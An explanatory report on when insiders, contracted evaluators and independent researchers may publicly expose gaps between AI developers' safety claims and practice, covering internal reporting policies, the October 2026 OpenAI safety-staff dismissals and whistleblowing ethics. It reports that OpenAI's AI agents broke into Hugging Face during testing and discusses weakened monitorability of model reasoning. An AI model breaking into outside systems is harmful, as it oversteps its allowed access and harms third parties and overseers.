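# When evaluators and whistleblowers may publicly expose gaps in AI safety

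## What a safety gap is, who can expose it, and through which routes

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish information about how dangerous their systems might be and what they do to keep them safe. Outsiders can check little of it, because the developer runs the tests, holds the records and writes the summary. Sometimes an employee, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher finds that the facts differ from the published account and has to decide whom to tell. People disagree about what entitles someone to go public. Some think the matter should stay inside the company or go to a regulator, others think the public should hear at once, and others take positions in between.

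Philosophers have long discussed a related question, the ethics of whistleblowing. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) describes a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her organisation through her work and reports it to end a harmful policy. The AI cases fit this description only in part. Some of the people concerned work for other organisations and have no tie to the developer. What they find is also often not a crime. Instead, a company has described a precaution in a document that no law required until recently, and then not taken it.

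### Where developers make their claims

Developers make their most formal claims in safety frameworks, published documents in which they state which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Publishing a framework was voluntary at first, but *California SB 53* (2025) now requires it of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must also comply with their frameworks.

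Companies usually publish a model report, also called a system card, with each new model, describing the tests on that model. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for a separate risk report. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company uses this report to explain its reasoning for going ahead with development and release.

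Executives also make promises about safety in posts, interviews and speeches, and these are safety claims even if no framework contains them. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 12 September 2026 that the company would widen access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Other claims are not public. Large developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and only an insider, an evaluator with unusual access or an official could notice a false statement in them.

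### The three forms of gap

A safety gap is a difference between what a developer says about the safety of its systems or practices and what is true. A company that releases a risky model and is open about the risk may be reckless, but it has no safety gap. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI alleges in a lawsuit that it dismissed him for warning executives about weak safeguards on its chatbot, which is mostly a complaint about carelessness. He also alleges that a co-founder misrepresented figures to avoid an audit under European rules, which would be a safety gap if true.

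The simplest safety gap is a broken commitment, where a developer said it would do something and did not. This is often hard to prove because many commitments are too vague to break. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, for Anthropic's framework, was 34%. Most companies attached phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as serious as pausing development. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A company that changes a commitment before having to act on it has not broken that commitment, even if the change is open to criticism.

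An overstated claim goes further than its evidence, though it may still be true. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an analyst working from published documents argues that developers report test results, often strong ones, without explaining why those results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. Some claims include too little detail to assess. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had disclosed its weapons-related testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, reporting that it had detected no meaningful increase in what malicious actors could do. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

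An undisclosed incident is an event where a system caused or nearly caused harm and the developer kept quiet about it. It is a safety gap when it contradicts the developer's published account, as when a company describes its monitoring as reliable a month after the monitoring failed. Silence alone is harder to call a gap, because the developer has made no claim that could be wrong.

California's SB 53 makes almost the same distinctions. It separately requires companies to comply with their safety frameworks, make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The reporting duty is narrow because most of the listed events involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A company can therefore keep many near misses private without breaking that rule.

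### Who finds out

Insiders are current or former employees and contractors who learned of the gap through their work. They see raw results, related messages and unwritten decisions. The European Commission, in *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)*, notes that they are often the first to know of a threat to the public interest. They have usually promised confidentiality. Departing OpenAI staff reportedly risked losing vested shares if they broke nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. In May 2024 Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company would change the agreement. Insiders can also lose their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff who, KJZZ reported, say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI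 says they mishandled sensitive information.

Insiders may not see everything. A tester may know exactly how many tests ran but not why a director thought that number was enough.

Contracted evaluators are outside organisations that test or review a developer's systems under an agreement with it. A prominent example is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. What an evaluator knows depends on what the developer shows it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most evaluators have tested models through a remote interface, which reveals little about the company's own practices. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's, learn far more. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its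 internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Evaluators usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get such access, and sometimes must accept limits on what notes they can take out of the building. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it asked the company to complete a checklist of the assumptions the review would rely on, but could not publish the answers. The main risk for an evaluator is losing the next contract. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on a developer for future work have an incentive to soften their findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer sets the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays for one.

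Independent researchers have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of use that any customer accepts. They read what the developer publishes, compare versions and run their own tests on publicly available models. They have no confidential information to leak, but their evidence is usually indirect. They have less to lose than an employee, but they can still face account suspension or legal reprisal. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and co-authors to protect good-faith testers from both.

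### The routes

| Route | Who hears of the gap | Who can take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal report | Managers, a safety team or the board | Insiders and contracted evaluators |
| Official report | A regulator or other authority | Anyone, with differing legal protection |
| Publication under agreement | The public, usually after the developer has reviewed the text | Contracted evaluators |
| Coordinated disclosure | The developer first, then the public after a fixed time or a fix | Mostly independent researchers |
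| Direct publicity | The press or the public, with no earlier step | Anyone |

Internal reports, official reports and direct publicity correspond to the channels in the European Union's whistleblower directive. Boot makes the same division and says that going to the public through the media raises the most ethical questions. The public may learn nothing from an official report. California, for example, exempts incident reports and employees' reports under its AI law from the state's public-records act.

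When evaluators publish under an agreement with a developer, the wording of the contract determines what they may disclose. A redaction right lets the developer remove certain information, such as trade secrets or security details, while a veto right lets it block the whole report. Charnock and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, an exit clause under which the developer may block the findings but the public still learns that an assessment took place, when, and for what purpose. Evaluators can also tell readers how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions.

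Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw first. The practice works well for a weak safeguard but less well for a misleading sentence in a model report, which the company could correct within hours and which would not help attackers.

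Whichever route a person uses, they can also wait until other specialists have examined the finding.

### Entitlement, law, accuracy and effect

A disclosure is legitimate if the person making it is entitled to do so. People can easily confuse this with whether the disclosure is lawful, is correct or does any good.

A person can be entitled to expose a safety gap even if the gap is legal or the disclosure is not. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that a company may release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any law, so an employee who exposes the breach might be exposing nothing illegal. A few months later, California closed part of that loophole for large developers. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, defend some disclosures of classified government information even though the people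 who make them often break the law.

The European directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, even if they were mistaken. Kumar and Santoro set a similar moral standard, under which people should not disclose anything they know to be false or lack adequate evidence for. This rules out wild guesses, even ones that turn out to be right.

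The effect of whistleblowing is harder to separate from its justification. Kumar and Santoro observe that someone with good motives may reach nobody, while an informer bent on revenge may bring criminals to justice. But *Whistleblowing*, a short textbook account from Oxford University Press, includes a view that whistleblowing is justified if it starts a chain of events that prevents serious harm. Taken literally, that would mean nobody could know whether they were entitled to speak until afterwards. A usable version has to depend on what effect the person could reasonably expect.

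### The grounds people appeal to

Preventing harm is the most familiar reason to disclose a safety gap, but it can also be a reason to stay silent. An exact account of how a model's biological safeguards fail would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop.

Another argument for speaking out is the refusal to be complicit. The philosopher Michael Davis, whom the Oxford textbook quotes, bases the duty to speak on the whistleblower's involvement in the wrong, not on any power to prevent harm. This argument is strong for an employee whose test results were used to support a misleading statement, but it doesn't apply to an independent researcher who had no part in it. The argument from the public's claim to know doesn't depend on involvement, because it holds that people who bear a risk have a claim to true information about it. The same textbook mentions the related position that whistleblowing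 is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy.

Consent usually counts against disclosure, because an employee accepted the organisation's rules when she joined. Many would add that she owes loyalty to her colleagues. Consent counts in favour of disclosure when the developer agreed beforehand that an evaluator could publish. A person has a mandate if someone authorised them to judge and to speak. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, whose objections Kumar and Santoro discuss, argues that government leakers whom nobody elected or appointed substitute their private judgement for that of accountable institutions. Evaluators can have a mandate, by contract or by statute, that an insider lacks.

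Those who appeal to fair procedure ask whether the developer had a chance to answer and whether the discloser tried existing channels. Kumar and Santoro accept that disclosure is unjustified where a public organisation has an established procedure for employees' concerns, but they disagree with the critics about cases where the procedure is absent or obstructs redress. Expert agreement matters because AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science, as Bommasani and colleagues note. One tester's alarming result may not hold up when checked again. Sagar adds that a leaker rarely knows the whole context. Kumar and Santoro reply that this is true of every choice under uncertainty, and that requiring complete information would rule out all disclosure.

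Theorists also differ over how unusual an act disclosure is. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) sorts the main accounts into two groups. The first treats whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience and a last resort, while the second treats it as an ordinary duty, part of how members of an organisation answer for what it does and correct it. The two groups therefore differ on whether the person who discloses or the colleagues who stayed silent must justify themselves.

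### A constructed case

In a hypothetical case, a developer writes in its safety framework that it will run 100 sessions of a biological-misuse test before releasing a model. In each session, a tester tries to get the model's help with making a biological weapon. The developer releases a model after 40 sessions but writes in the model report that it tested the model "in line with our framework".

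This case combines a broken commitment with an overstated claim, but involves no incident. The missing sessions weaken the evidence, and one can estimate by how much. If the model has a fault that surfaces on average once in fifty sessions, and the sessions are independent, forty sessions would miss it about 45% of the time (0.98 to the power 40), and a hundred would miss it about 13% of the time. This doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and the developer may have had an unpublished reason for running fewer sessions, such as confidence in some other test.

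An employee who ran the tests knows the count, but she owes the company confidentiality and could lose her job for revealing it. A contracted evaluator also knows the count from records it saw during a review, but its agreement forbids it to reveal them. If it breaks the agreement, it can expect to lose future access to this developer's systems, and perhaps to every other developer's. An independent researcher has inferred from published dates that the company is very unlikely to have had time for 100 sessions. He can say so without breaking a promise, but he may be wrong.

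## The case for confidentiality and internal reporting

A developer would probably tell the employee who knows about the forty test sessions to raise the matter with her manager, then with the team that handles complaints, and, if that failed, with a government agency. It would also tell her not to discuss it with a journalist or a friend at an outside safety organisation. OpenAI asks roughly this of its staff. There are good arguments for this position, and some people who don't work for a developer accept part of it, though critics sometimes treat it as an excuse for secrecy.

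### Why a company may ask for silence

The company showed the employee the test records because she had agreed to keep them secret. It could never have relied on that promise if she were free to break it whenever doing so seemed likely to do some good. She also gave up less than people often assume. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report to outside authorities, including Congress, at any time without telling the company. So she has agreed only not to choose for herself which outsiders learn what she knows.

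Developers also have real secrets. The most valuable is a model's architecture, the basic design of the network, which can save a rival a long series of failed experiments. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR access close to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Spying is also a risk. A few weeks before OpenAI dismissed three researchers that autumn, police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Even if an outside researcher is honest, a secret on their personal phone is easier to steal than one on the company's own systems.

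Some leaks could make AI less safe. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused, but also worried publicly about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a design makes models both more powerful and harder to monitor, leaking its details as a warning also helps competitors copy it. This is a much stronger reason to keep the technical details confidential than to withhold the fact that a company is giving up some ability to monitor its models.

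Confidentiality also protects candid discussion, because people admit mistakes and voice half-formed worries more readily when they don't expect them to be made public. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, accepted a limit of this kind when it agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Leaks also tend to make companies restrict who may see sensitive results, which may leave fewer insiders able to notice the next safety gap.

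Loyalty gives employees another reason to keep confidences, though a weaker one than employers might like. A leaked chat log exposes the colleague who wrote it, and she never agreed to that. It is harder to see what an employee owes the company itself beyond what she promised. Many people join a safety team because they believe in the developer's stated mission, so loyalty to that mission may give them a reason to speak. Telling managers that they are breaking their own rules does not seem disloyal.

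One employee rarely knows the whole context, an objection Sagar raises against government leakers. OpenAI gives this as its reason for handling safety concerns in ordinary work discussions first. This is a strong argument against going straight to the press, but only a weak one against demanding an explanation, because if missing context would settle the matter, someone in the company can supply it.

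Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, holds a limited version of this view. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock says that California law protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell the press or private third parties. Bullock adds that the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, but declines to judge whether OpenAI's dismissals were right.

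### What happens to an internal report

This position depends on companies having an internal channel for reporting concerns. OpenAI published its policy on reporting concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, summarised Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

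| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What staff can report | Misconduct, and any good-faith worry that its technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; separate policies cover other misconduct |
| Who receives the report | A manager or, for escalation, the Compliance team, which can pass it to senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer |
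| Anonymity | Yes, through an "Integrity Line" that allows replies | Yes, through a system from the outside vendor NAVEX |
| Promised protection | No retaliation for good-faith reports, whether internal or to an authority | No retaliation for reporting suspected breaches |

OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief, so an employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In certain cases, it may also ask the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case whether anyone has retaliated.

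Safety concerns follow a different path. The Compliance team consults experts and decides whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If they did, it can close the matter. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Suppose the tester worked at OpenAI and reported the forty sessions. Her complaint would fit the policy well, since its first example of a safety concern is failure to comply with the company's safety framework. But Compliance might find that the responsible executives knew about the forty sessions and accepted them, and close the matter while the sentence in the model report still misled the public. The procedure can catch a decision that somebody made without authority or without the facts, but it has no step for checking whether a public statement is true.

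In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen earlier recommendations. It also found no way to appeal, no clear account of how independent Compliance is from executives, and no binding language that would let employees enforce the promise against retaliation beyond what the law already provides. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so it probably looks hard for faults, but anyone can check these omissions against the policy's text.

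Other developers have disclosed less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collects companies' survey answers, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies by January 2026 either. Employees can't easily judge a channel whose rules outsiders have never been able to examine, and the public can't tell whether silence from inside means there are no problems.

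### Whether internal channels work

The best evidence that internal reporting systems work comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analyzes more than a million reports that employees of American public companies made through systems supplied by NAVEX, the vendor that Anthropic also uses. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer problems later. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

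This is an association across companies, and managers who listen to complaints may well avoid lawsuits for other reasons. But the result is evidence that hotlines aren't only for show, and it gives companies a selfish reason to want reports.

It is much harder to apply to AI developers. A lawsuit needs someone who knows they have been harmed, and skipping sixty test sessions harms nobody until something goes badly wrong. The typical hotline complaint concerns something like harassment, theft or false accounts, which a company usually gains by stopping, but a safety gap may be the reason a product shipped on time. And since AI developers don't publish how many reports they receive or what they do with them, outsiders can't repeat the comparison for them, though AIWI reports that Anthropic has informally given METR some figures on the use of its system.

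Stubben and Welch measured outcomes for companies, which may differ from outcomes for the people who report. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The insider had reported internally first in 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblower cases in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same population, reporting internally would be associated with roughly six times the risk of retaliation (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). The populations probably differ, and an employer can hardly punish someone whose report it never hears about. Still, the figures show that many people use internal channels and that some of them face retaliation.

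In at least one apparent case, a warning inside an AI company reached the right people and changed nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress, which says that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so the account is not first-hand. OpenAI later said that its new monitors, in a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests that better monitoring would have been worth having. By the standard in OpenAI's own policy,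 though, the internal process may have worked, because the people entitled to decide heard the concern and made a decision.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all argued for keeping AI models monitorable. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and staff can read it to see what a model is doing. Balesni and Korbak had helped lead a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve this ability, and their co-authors included leaders from several companies, OpenAI among them. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact when METR investigated the Hugging Face breach.

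Within weeks of The Information's article about Astra, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. According to Hindustan Times, the company's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and had worked on METR's investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

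OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published the day before. The leaders denied that raising safety concerns had anything to do with it, and said the company had encouraged and supported the three in speaking up. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It later said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason.

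The researchers say they shared no confidential information outside the company. In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board and safety committees, they wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and denied being the source for The Information. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve monitorability, and to let staff keep talking openly with outside safety researchers. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised his conversations with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Korbak says the company gave him one reason, the way he communicated with METR, and gave it only orally. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang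 says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. The company's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

Both accounts fit much of what is public. The investigation began with a press leak, so OpenAI had a reason unrelated to the researchers' opinions to look for a source, and it had earlier given two of them sensitive work with outsiders. But it dismissed three people who had pressed the same uncomfortable point, and they report being given different reasons. As of late October, OpenAI had not made public what information they allegedly passed on, to whom, or when. Nolan, citing Bloomberg, reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but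 the company has not confirmed this. The three say they never received a written explanation.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Sam Altman eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared and why that justified firing them, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to fire staff who share safety information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that puts growth above safety. None of these reports mentions a lawsuit by the three researchers.

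The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from outside evaluators, but in mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four, including METR. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The argument over how much OpenAI is willing to show outside evaluators continues.

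A similar dispute arose earlier, in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### When the duty lapses

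Someone who promises to keep a company's secrets has not promised to help it mislead people. The company has a legitimate interest in hiding a new architecture from rivals. It has no comparable interest in hiding that it ran forty test sessions after promising a hundred, because that number is useful only to people deciding whether to believe the company. The duty of confidentiality is therefore weakest where an employee can describe the gap between what the company promised and what it did without giving technical detail. It may still cover everything else she knows, such as the content of the tests.

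Her promise to use the company's own channels also depends on the company running them honestly. If it punishes people who use them, or lets the executive she is complaining about decide the outcome, she no longer has to use them first. That doesn't entitle her to go straight to the press, because she may still be able to go to a regulator or Congress. In its policy, OpenAI makes a similar concession to staff in the European Union, because the law there requires it. It tells them that public disclosure may be protected if nobody acted on an earlier report in time, if the danger is imminent, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. It makes no such concession to employees in San Francisco, though it's hard to see why the moral position should depend on where they work.

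Developers who present the official route as the proper alternative to public disclosure have not always helped make it safe. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. One unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter while AIWI was campaigning for developers to publish their internal policies.

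The three dismissed researchers say they kept their duty of confidentiality, not that it had lapsed. Whether it had lapsed matters only if OpenAI's account is right, and then the answer depends on what they shared. If they shared details of the architecture, the company's claim to secrecy is at its strongest, though it would be weaker if the design contradicted something OpenAI had told the public about monitoring. There may have been little to expose on that point, because OpenAI's own documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor, as *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) notes while also criticising the dismissals.

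### What a company must show

In a dispute like this, the developer makes the accusation, gathers the evidence, decides the case and chooses what to publish. OpenAI's policy lists Global Security Investigations among the teams to which staff can report misconduct, and according to the Journal, the same team called in the three researchers. An employee who knows this might reasonably hesitate to report misconduct to that team.

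OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Employers often do, for good reason, and a detailed public statement might confirm the leaked information. But neither point explains withholding a written reason from the people it dismissed. If they leaked the information, they already know what it was. If they didn't, the company could describe its allegation without repeating the information in full. A letter stating which rule they allegedly broke, when, and who received the information would let them respond. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write with specific concerns.

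The company could also let someone independent, such as an outside arbitrator or directors who had no part in the decision, review the evidence in confidence. They would need to see how OpenAI treated others who did the same. Korbak says that disappearing messages are basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If many colleagues used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look weak. If OpenAI had dismissed people for similar breaches who had never criticised it, the charge of retaliation would be much weaker.

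It also matters whether the rule was clear in advance. OpenAI can point to its January policy, which lists disclosure to third parties without permission and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. The researchers answer that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing its procedures as it went along. The policy doesn't settle this, because the outside authorities it names are government bodies. An employee who talks to a private evaluator therefore depends entirely on the company's authorisation, which is hard to prove later if it was given orally. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. He says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise concerns at all. He is hardly a neutral witness, but figures on how many staff used the Integrity Line before and after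 October would help to show whether he is right.

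## The case for going public only as a last resort

An employee can accept the argument for confidentiality and still find that the company's own channels have failed her. Many philosophers, and the judges who apply European human-rights law, think she may then tell the public, but only as a last resort, after less damaging routes have failed or when they plainly would fail.

### De George and Bok

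Richard De George, an American philosopher of business ethics, worked out the best-known version of this view around 1980. He was asking whether engineers at Ford should have gone public about the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. De George holds that an employee is permitted to go public if:

1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
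2. she has told her immediate superior about the danger and about her moral concern; and
3. her superior did nothing effective, and she then used up the other channels inside the company, going to the board if necessary.

She is obliged to go public only if two more things are true:

4. she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right; and
5. she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the needed change, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

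De George sets a higher bar for a duty to blow the whistle than for permission to do so because whistleblowers often lose their careers, and he doesn't think morality demands that sacrifice when speaking out would probably achieve nothing. He requires documents only for the duty, though people sometimes cite this requirement as a limit on who may speak. Read literally, his conditions for permission include no standard of evidence, so an employee with only a strong suspicion could go to the press once the board had ignored her, which few people would accept.

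The harm condition is harder to apply to AI. Ford's engineers could explain how the tank failed, but the employee in the constructed case knows only that her company ran 40 test sessions after promising 100. Suppose that, before testing, there was a 10% chance the model had a fault that appears in one session out of 50 on average, and that the 40 sessions found nothing. The chance that the model has the fault is now about 4.7% (0.0446 divided by 0.0446 + 0.9). After 100 clean sessions, it would have been about 1.5%. The remaining risk is roughly three times what it would have been if the company had kept its promise, but the model probably doesn't have the fault.

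Read strictly, De George's conditions don't permit her to speak publicly, because she can't say that the model will do serious harm. It is more sensible to read them loosely and count a small chance of a catastrophe as serious. Even then, they concern only the danger itself and give no weight to the misleading sentence in the model report. Someone who thinks the public has a claim to accurate information about risks will find them incomplete.

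The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in a 1980 essay that whistleblowers should go public only as a last resort. She describes whistleblowing as dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. Because the whistleblower is dissenting for the public's benefit, she should get her facts right and point to a specific, present danger, not a vague foreboding. Because she is acting against her own team, she should first try routes that don't betray its trust. And because she accuses particular people, she owes them fairness, including a chance to answer. Bok is therefore wary of anonymous accusations, though she recognises that they are safer for the accuser.

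This account suggests what the employee should say as well as when to say it. The company can answer an accusation like "We ran 40 sessions and the report implies 100" by producing its records, but an employee who says "My director lied to get the model out" is accusing a person of something she probably can't know.

### Three cases in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights turned this view into a legal test in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). The court decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. Its rulings don't bind a company in San Francisco, but they are the most detailed attempt by any court covered in this report to define when an employee may break confidence.

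Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. Four police officers under investigation for ill-treating detainees had asked politicians for help, and the deputy speaker of parliament sent the prosecutor general a note urging him to get personally involved. Prosecutors dropped the case. In January 2003, days after Moldova's president called on officials to resist such pressure, Guja gave the note and another letter to a newspaper, and his office dismissed him.

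*Heinisch v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2011) concerned a nurse at a home for the elderly run by Vivantes, a state-owned company. She complained to her superiors about staff shortages for almost two years. Through her lawyer, she then filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of fraud, and Vivantes dismissed her without notice.

*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, involved a private employer, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Raphaël Halet gave a journalist sixteen confidential documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, which later formed part of the "Luxleaks" publications. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. Guja, Heinisch and Halet all won at the European Court, Halet by twelve votes to five.

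### The six criteria

The court set out six factors to weigh in *Guja* and refined them in *Halet*. It considers each one separately, without ranking them, and then reaches an overall judgment.

An employee should report first to a superior or another competent authority, and go to the public only where such a report is "clearly impracticable". Guja hadn't complained to anyone, but his office had no procedure for such reports, and the prosecutor general had known about the note for six months without acting. The judges therefore accepted that he could go to a newspaper.

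In *Heinisch* the judges decided that an employee needn't keep complaining once her employer has ignored repeated warnings. Heinisch had also gone to prosecutors before going public, which counted in her favour. *Halet* added another exception. The tax arrangements Halet disclosed were legal and were PwC's ordinary business, so the judges saw no point in asking him to persuade his managers to stop, and accepted that he could go straight to the media.

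The European Court of Human Rights has also refused protection on this ground. According to *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a summary its registry updated in February 2026, an employee may not count as a whistleblower if he knew of an internal channel and can't convincingly explain why he didn't use it.

**Authenticity.** The court expects people to check their information as carefully as circumstances allow. Nobody disputed that Guja's letters were genuine. Heinisch's allegations were harder to prove, but official inspectors had already blamed staff shortages for poor care. The judges held that someone who files a criminal complaint in good faith can't be expected to foresee whether it will lead to charges. In *Halet* the court confirmed that a whistleblower who checked diligently keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong. In 2021, however, it found that a Liechtenstein doctor's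 dismissal didn't violate his rights, because he had accused a colleague of killing patients by euthanasia without checking as far as he could have.

This criterion adds a standard of evidence, which De George's conditions for permissible whistleblowing lack. That standard is lower than the one he sets for a duty to blow the whistle, because it requires reasonable checking rather than documents that would convince an outsider.

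**Good faith.** A personal grudge or a hope of gain weakens a claim to protection. The court rejected a British prison officer's claim in 2021 because he had sold information to a journalist. The court is more lenient about mixed motives. Heinisch may also have wanted better working conditions for herself, and her complaint was somewhat exaggerated, but she still won her case.

Motive is the least convincing of the six tests for whether the public should hear something. The figure of forty sessions is equally accurate whoever reveals it. A grudge is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it matters much less once someone has confirmed the claim. The European Union's whistleblower law has no good-faith condition, as a German whistleblowers' organisation pointed out to the judges in *Halet*.

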